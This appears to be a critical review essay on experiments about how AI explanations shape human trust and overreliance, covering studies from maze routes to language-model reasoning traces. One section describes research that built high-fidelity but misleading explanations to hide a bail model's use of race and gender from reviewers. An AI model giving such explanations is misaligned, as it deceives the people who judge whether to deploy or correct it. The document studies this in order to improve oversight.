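All ten people given real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine of the ten given empty explanations and two of the ten given none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did. The researchers gave no significance tests because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives *p* ≈ 0.005 for the difference in trust between the groups with empty explanations and no explanations, and *p*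 ≈ 0.09 for the difference in how many of them chose the salad.

One explanation, though, was that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise of a better result is informative, and the group without explanations apparently didn't get it. Three people who refused the salad mentioned this promise. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that the mere presence of an explanation builds trust, but a cleaner test would make the same promise to everyone and vary only the reason.

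*My, my, how can I resist you?*, a study of the Eurovision Song Contest by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found the opposite. People saw an AI's predictions of whether a song was a winner or a loser, some with "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Those given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI and tended to go with their own intuition instead. The results may differ because many people have opinions about pop songs, while few know how many calories an imaginary nurse should eat.

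### Highlighting the dog or the grass

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) simulated a cat-or-dog classifier and drew by hand the highlights that explained its labels. Meaningful highlights covered features such as ears and snouts, while meaningless ones covered the background or a nondescript patch of fur. Sixty students each reviewed 40 photographs with the classifier's labels and either meaningful highlights, meaningless ones or none. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. The students then predicted whether it would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and afterwards estimated its overall accuracy.

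All the groups had watched the classifier succeed and fail equally often, but students who saw meaningless highlights expected significantly more mistakes on the new photographs than either of the other groups did. They also gave lower estimates of overall accuracy than students who saw no highlights. Students who saw meaningful highlights did not rate the classifier as more accurate than students who saw none did.

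This is evidence that not every explanation is reassuring. If students had taken the highlights only as a sign of competence, a box around some grass would have reassured them as much as one around a dog's face. But people can easily tell a cat from a dog, so, as with the offensive tweets, the result might not hold for advice that people can't check.

Nourani and colleagues describe the students with meaningless highlights as underestimating the classifier, and they did underestimate its record on the first 40 photographs. But their pessimism about new photographs seems quite reasonable. Like Shen's chocolate sauce classifier, a classifier that identifies dogs by the grass behind them may well fail when the next dog is on a carpet. The same reasoning supports the caution of the people who saw that the fake-news assistant relied on keywords. Neither experiment could have shown this caution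 to be right, because the researchers had either fixed the accuracy in advance or never run the classifier on the new cases.

### A misleading explanation of a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to deceive readers. Their system predicted whether defendants on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a system should and should not use. The students overwhelmingly ruled out race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts most students wanted.

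They also produced three explanations of the model, each a simpler set of rules that imitated its predictions. An explanation's *fidelity* is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model. All three had a fidelity above 97%, including two that never mentioned race or gender.

This is possible because the facts about a person are correlated. In the simplest case, a model uses only a prohibited feature $x_2$, while its explanation uses only a permitted feature $x_1$:

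$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the explanation *E* matches the model *B* on every case, so its fidelity is perfect even though it names the wrong feature. The same thing happens approximately in bail data when other facts about defendants together reveal their race or gender.

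Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
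| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are very large, and they are strong evidence that people read the content of explanations. All of the students saw rules in the same format, and those who read about race and gender rejected the model even when the explanation also included the facts they wanted. The students' written reasons confirm this. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did little to protect those who saw a misleading explanation.

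Almost everyone who saw the actual rules rejected the model, so transparency worked here. The law students only had to notice the word "race" to object to the bail model, whereas the buyers in the apartment experiments had to connect a coefficient with something odd about one particular apartment. The students were also judging whether to use a model at all, with as much time as they wanted, which is closer to inspecting a model than to making a series of decisions with it.

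People can also react to the content of an explanation without making better decisions. In an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, described in Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted information relevant to the task. The participants suspected the AI of bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

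These results help to explain how people can read explanations and still accept more wrong advice. Reading helps someone judge a single answer only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones. In the bird experiment they often looked equally good, since a mistaken suggestion could come with two convincing photographs of the wrong species. For the LSAT questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every wrong answer. A participant who studied that argument carefully might well have found it more persuasive than one who ignored it. (Explanations that make an answer easy to check are a different matter, and some of them do reduce overreliance.)

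### Overrating one's own understanding

An explanation may also make people think they understand a system better than they do. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People tend to think they know how a familiar device works until they have to explain it. In the meal app experiment, eight of the ten people given empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real ones.

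Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in users of a system that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The participants, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, had no technical background. They saw SHAP explanations of individual predictions, laid out like a spreadsheet, and tried to work out how the system behaved in general. Their confidence in their understanding fell when the researchers examined it.

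People who overrate their understanding of a system do not necessarily over-rely on it, since they may feel sure of how it works and still distrust it. Overrating and overreliance occurred together in the experiment with job applicants, but that does not establish that one caused the other. The drop in confidence more directly affects researchers who measure understanding by questionnaire, because people are likely to rate their understanding higher before being tested on it than after.

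## Experiments in which people use explanations to catch errors

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because they make advice little easier to check. For example, someone checking an argument for an LSAT answer has to work through the question anyway. In this account, people who receive advice can accept it without effort, or they can engage with the task by doing it themselves or checking the advice. They weigh the effort of engaging against the benefit, often without being aware of it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task, and otherwise changes little. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice and not just a built-in bias.

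### Mazes with a marked route

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route marked on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check a suggestion by following the route, while the others had to solve the maze.

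The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Participants practised with feedback and then continued without it. The researchers report most of the effects as estimates from a statistical model. These estimates appear to be in log-odds, and the table shows them converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 5.7 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 5.7 times as high in the first condition as in the second.

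| Comparison | Maze | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation against marked route | Small | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation against marked route | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation against marked route | Large | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions against marked route | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions against marked route | Large | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
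| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents | Large | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On the large mazes, the marked route clearly reduced overreliance. The researchers don't report whether it also led people to reject more correct suggestions, but if it did, this did not cancel the gain, because people were more accurate overall. On the medium mazes, the researchers predicted a reduction but did not find a clear one. On the small mazes, they predicted no difference and count that prediction as confirmed, but the interval is far too wide for that. It is compatible with anything from an almost ninefold cut in the odds of overreliance to a fivefold increase.

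The written directions ("left, up, right, up") described the same route, but people had to trace it themselves. Those who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. This supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. It also counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation builds trust, as it seemed to in the meal app experiment. (The people with written directions took part separately, and the researchers compared them with participants from the first experiment.)

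In another version, the marked route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, though each faced only three. Also, a program that could detect where its route crossed a wall could have avoided the wall.

The experiment on rewards had 114 participants, who earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so accepting every suggestion would cost about 12 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one, compared with a perfect score. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake, which is hard to explain if overreliance is a fixed habit. The marked route helped here too, with an odds ratio of about 12.

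Finally, researchers measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. Participants could do a maze without an explanation for 100 credits or with one for fewer, and the researchers adjusted the smaller offer after each choice to find the point at which people were indifferent. People gave up about 17 more credits for a marked route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a marked route than for written directions. They evidently noticed how much effort an explanation saved, although this doesn't show that they weigh that saving every time they accept advice.

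The mazes suited the theory unusually well because a route crossed a wall only when the suggested exit was wrong. A flaw in the explanation therefore always meant a wrong answer. A real system might give the right answer for a bad reason, and a user who spotted the flaw would then reject good advice.

Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a more realistic task. In two experiments, people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. They suggest that five paragraphs were still easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming, scanning or searching. This is plausible, but the researchers revised their hypotheses and changed the task after a disappointing result. They did register their hypotheses for most of the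 maze experiments in advance.

They explain Bansal and colleagues' results similarly, suggesting that the reviews were too easy to judge and the LSAT arguments too hard to follow. This reasoning can account for almost any null result unless researchers measure in advance how much effort the AI's explanations save.

### Whether an explanation lets people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Improvement here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which the paper calls complementary performance.

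They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard computing problems, which take a long time to find but little time to check. For example, it can be very difficult to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking along the borders. A marked route through a maze is useful in the same way, because it is easier to check than to find.

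Feature weights for a risk score don't let people check whether the prediction is right. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and shows that age and previous arrests counted most towards the prediction. A judge can see how the program reached its answer and may find the factors sensible, but still can't tell from the weights whether this defendant will reoffend. Even a complete and accurate account of the program would not show that, because the outcome also depends on things that are missing from the program's data and unknown to the judge. The coefficients in the apartment experiments also let people check the model's arithmetic, but not what an apartment would sell for.

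The format of an explanation matters less than what it proves. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can be confident that the answer is right. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, the reader still has to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind. Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, an explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a valid route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, however the program found the route.

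When people can't check an answer, its explanation can mislead them. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as it did with the photographs of similar birds, or a poor reason for a right one. People given a poor reason may reject the right answer, and even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem themselves.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies according to whether the explanation allowed checking and whether it led to complementary performance:

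| Explanation | Complementary performance | Unclear whether the explanation helped | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The three unclear cases include the beer reviews, where people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but did just as well when the AI gave no explanations. The pattern is striking, and I expect some of it would survive a stricter test, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known and had no separate measure of how easy each one was to check.

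Fok and Weld classify the written arguments for answers to the LSAT questions as not allowing verification, although each question has a demonstrably right answer and a written argument seems like the kind of explanation that would let someone check it. Their classification may be fair, since the researchers in the LSAT study also wrote concise arguments for the wrong answers. But whether a reader can check the answer then depends on the quality of the argument and the reader's skill, which are difficult to judge from a description of the study.

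The Wikipedia experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues abandoned fit the theory badly, because highlighting the answer in a passage is almost the same as the Einstein example but had no large effect. The medium mazes also fit badly, because the marked route made the answers easy to check but didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Both results make more sense if an explanation must save people a lot of work, as well as let them check the answer, to reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they treat verification as a matter of degree and say that an explanation has to make checking sufficiently easier.

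Wang and Yin found that showing people which features counted most towards a prediction helped them tell right advice from wrong, although such information rarely proves that an answer is correct. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can occasionally expose a glaring flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They also limit their claim to individual decisions. The law students who rejected a model because it used race were deciding whether to deploy it, so they are not a counterexample.

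The argument also raises a problem for the usual measure of overreliance. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measure, a loan officer who follows the advice both times has relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and has made no mistake if the AI turns out to be wrong. The usual measure is still reasonable for mazes, where a careful person can find the answer.

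### Making people decide, wait or ask

If many explanations are hard to check, another approach is to make people put in the effort. Doctors already interrupt hasty judgements with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

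A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements to reduce carbohydrates and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. It explained its four best replacements by their carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful user could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

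Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. Each participant used two designs, chosen at random. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to replace:

| Share of choices | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
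|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong choice | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI. When the complete answer was counted, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting. Adding the confidence percentage also made no significant difference.

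Buçinca and colleagues do not report underreliance for each design, but the table gives a good indication. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If people who saw advice immediately were right on 8% of those and 56% of all questions, they must have been right on about 72% of the questions where the AI was right:

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72$$

The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. People therefore seem to have caught more bad advice but used less good advice, which would explain why their overall accuracy barely changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment this way. Every group with an AI also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

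Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but this rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, which could simply mean that trusting people are more likely to follow bad advice, whatever the design. On average, people trusted the forcing designs less (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

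People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, showed the clearest dislike of the forcing designs. They trusted and liked them significantly less, even though the designs reduced their overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants, ratings hardly changed and overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing designs mostly help people who are already good at the task. This may be true for the complete answer, but both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

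### Changing the explanation as trust changes

Forcing everyone to think harder about every answer wastes effort if only some people trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when a user's trust was very low or very high. The participants were laypeople answering two-option science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

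These ratings predicted what people did next. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (The rates count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.)

When trust fell below 5, the researchers showed people a short argument for the AI's answer, written by the language model GPT-4o, and made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. In these cases, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% across three versions of the experiment, and final accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. The sum of underreliance and overreliance also fell, so people were not just accepting every AI answer. Showing the arguments all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall.

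A different group saw reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong when their trust rose above 8. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates again fell, so any increase in underreliance was smaller than the drop in overreliance. Using both kinds of argument, each at the appropriate level of trust, worked better overall than using either alone.

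The effect of a delay seems to depend on when it comes. On the science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice appeared reduced overreliance and improved accuracy among people whose trust was high. When trust was low, showing "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice did not help. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait, so the wait may have caused part of the result for supporting arguments.

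The approach also worked on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was low, underreliance fell from 65% to 44%, and when trust was high, overreliance fell from 56% to 42%.

These are among the most encouraging results for explanations, but each group had only 20 or 30 people, and some contributed many more low-trust or high-trust moments than others. The interventions could also change people's later trust, and therefore which moments the researchers compared. Most importantly, people rated their trust after every problem and immediately learned the right answer, and few real users do either. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's previous interactions instead of their ratings, but their methods were poor at detecting when trust was low or high.

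### Evidence about how a model behaves

Shen proposes giving users *behaviour certificates* instead of an account of how a model works. A certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. For example, if an image classifier recognises a photograph but fails when someone rotates it, the certificate would pair that result with the conclusion that the classifier will probably fail on other rotated photographs. The evidence can also come from looking inside the model, as in the chocolate sauce example.

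A good certificate has to be correct, understandable and relevant to the job. For instance, evidence that a medical model works for one hospital's patients doesn't show that it works for another's. Developers would write the certificates in both technical and plain language. Shen expects that certificates describing failures will be especially useful for reducing excessive trust.

Some clinicians want this kind of evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for proof that the tool had been clinically validated. But Shen's paper is a theoretical argument and does not test certificates on users.

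Experiments described earlier tested similar information. People trusted a model more when they learned that it was more accurate, and the warning about oddly laid-out apartments helped them correct its price estimates. They did not need to understand the model to use either piece of information. But a certificate is less useful than a marked route for checking a particular answer, unless the certificate describes that kind of case.

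In Dzindolet's soldier experiment, explaining that tree shading could mislead the detector raised people's trust in it, whether or not it was accurate. That explanation was close to a certificate of failure, so a certificate that described a model's weaknesses without giving its error rate could easily have the same effect.

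## Experiments with explanations and reasoning written by language models

In most of the earlier experiments, an explanation was a chart, some highlighted words or a short statement that researchers had prepared. Language models write whole paragraphs of explanation, whether or not the user asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these models usually add supporting details to a factual answer and a derivation to a mathematical one. They probably do this because developers train them partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed responses.

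Prose is easier to follow than a chart of feature weights. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned technical explanations into short stories. People found the stories more convincing about nine times out of ten. They also tended to understand the AI's reasoning much better, but did not agree with it more often.

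But a model's explanation usually supports its answer, right or wrong, and doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. Many users don't realise this. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, often because the responses were laid out step by step or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

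### Agreeing with a model that shows its reasoning

In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the experimenters told them that the AI did not have it. The formula that determined the correct decision gave personality fit the most weight, 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

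Participants made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not find out which ones were correct. One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a single line of reasoning leading to the recommendation, and a third group saw three lines of reasoning that all led to it.

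| Reasoning shown | Agreement, first 20 candidates | Agreement, last 20 candidates | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Reasoning raised agreement more in the second half, when people had a good reason to overrule the AI. Extensive reasoning had no more effect on agreement than brief reasoning. The increases were small, with the largest at 4.4 percentage points, or less than one candidate in 20. All were statistically significant except the one for brief reasoning in the first half. People who saw reasoning still used the extra rating that only they had. Their agreement fell by about nine points when they received it, compared with 11.5 points among people who saw no reasoning.

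The smaller gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the title suggests, because the gain is a person's accuracy in the second half minus their accuracy in the first. It shrinks if they do worse in the second half or better in the first. Chen and colleagues say that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. At least part of the three-point shortfall therefore comes from people doing better in the first half.

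More agreement with a model that is usually right can easily improve decisions. Suppose a model is right on a proportion *p* of yes-or-no questions. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by $\Delta r$ points and of wrong answers by $\Delta w$ points, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p\,\Delta r - (1-p)\,\Delta w$$

If acceptance of both right and wrong answers rises by four points, accuracy rises by two points with a model that is right 75% of the time, and by 3.6 points with one that is right 95% of the time. A purely persuasive explanation lowers overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than half the time or the explanation is much more persuasive when the answer is wrong. As with the beer reviews, accuracy can rise on average but still fall on the questions that the model gets wrong.

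Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion directly with 320 people, who predicted whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave them predictions that were right about 68% of the time for students and 74% for incomes. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone learned after each case whether they had been right.

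Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not. With a model that is right about 70% of the time, a five-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy by only two points, which a study with 80 people per type of explanation could easily miss. Exploratory analyses suggest that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

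### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation using problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. They judged whether each answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

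One group of 25 people saw only the answers. A second saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation that argued for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust |
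|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was highest among people who saw the answer alone, yet they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. They suggest in a footnote that the people who saw no explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may be true, but the experiment was designed to study that situation, and the other groups had no more expertise.

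Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers above the baseline, by about four percentage points. The trace didn't change acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right ones by nearly 15 points, so people who saw the trace judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. None of these results is very certain, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one-sided arguments did harm or that two-sided ones helped.

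Showing both sides still deserves a larger test. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw arguments for and against the AI's answer accepted seven percentage points fewer wrong answers and seven points more right ones than people who saw no explanation. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, reasons against the AI's answer also reduced overreliance among people who trusted it highly. The apparent drawbacks in Palod and colleagues' study are that people who saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than people who saw a trace or a one-sided argument, and that they had to read a case against every answer, including the correct ones.

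Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, even though a different model had written them afterwards. They rated the trace, which R1 had produced on the way to its answer, helpful only 56.5% of the time. Traces that people found unhelpful may still have served as a warning. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and their judgment of the answer was correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% when they found the trace helpful.

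*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language model's explanations can improve people's judgement. Each of the 80 participants got ten LSAT questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time. The expert explanations in the table came from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
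|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and a merely persuasive explanation could not achieve both. They also did better than the model alone, though they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, but the differences in accuracy are large and statistically significant. No group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether its help made people better than they would have been alone.

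The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

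In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

This contrast may arise because people can find a flaw in a verbal argument about a verbal question, but must inspect a pattern themselves to know whether a description of it is right. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. It also fits the weaker results for the expert explanations, if the flaws in the arguments that researchers wrote for wrong answers were harder to find than the flaws in ChatGPT-5's. Cohen and colleagues did not test either idea.

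### Errors and tone within the reasoning

Readers can treat a bad argument as a warning only if they notice that it is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to see which ones people would notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail.

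Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. Since 15.5% reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. The researchers also asked them directly whether there was an error, so ordinary users who are not looking for errors may notice fewer.

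People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23). Park and colleagues emphasise that people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, and suggest that agreement discourages scrutiny. But it is at least as likely that noticing an error makes people agree less, and the researchers acknowledge not having shown that agreement reduces attention. A verdict can also be right when the reasoning for it is flawed, so agreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake.

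The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely". People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These percentages seem to include the sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. Its effect was strongest for missing steps, the errors that people already found hardest to spot. Tone did not significantly affect trust or agreement, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed its effect on error reports.

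Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning that six language models wrote for the same kind of scenario. When the six models checked reasoning themselves, in the same task as the participants, they found only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the sound reasoning. People shown that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

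### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is correct. Across two experiments, 301 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

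The researchers used the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

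In the second experiment, each person saw explanations whose length varied from question to question. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34 words. Some answers came with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

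This may be compatible with the hiring experiment, in which people agreed with the AI equally often after brief and extensive reasoning, because one study measured confidence and the other measured agreement. Someone can become more confident in an answer they would have accepted anyway, so length may affect confidence without affecting agreement.

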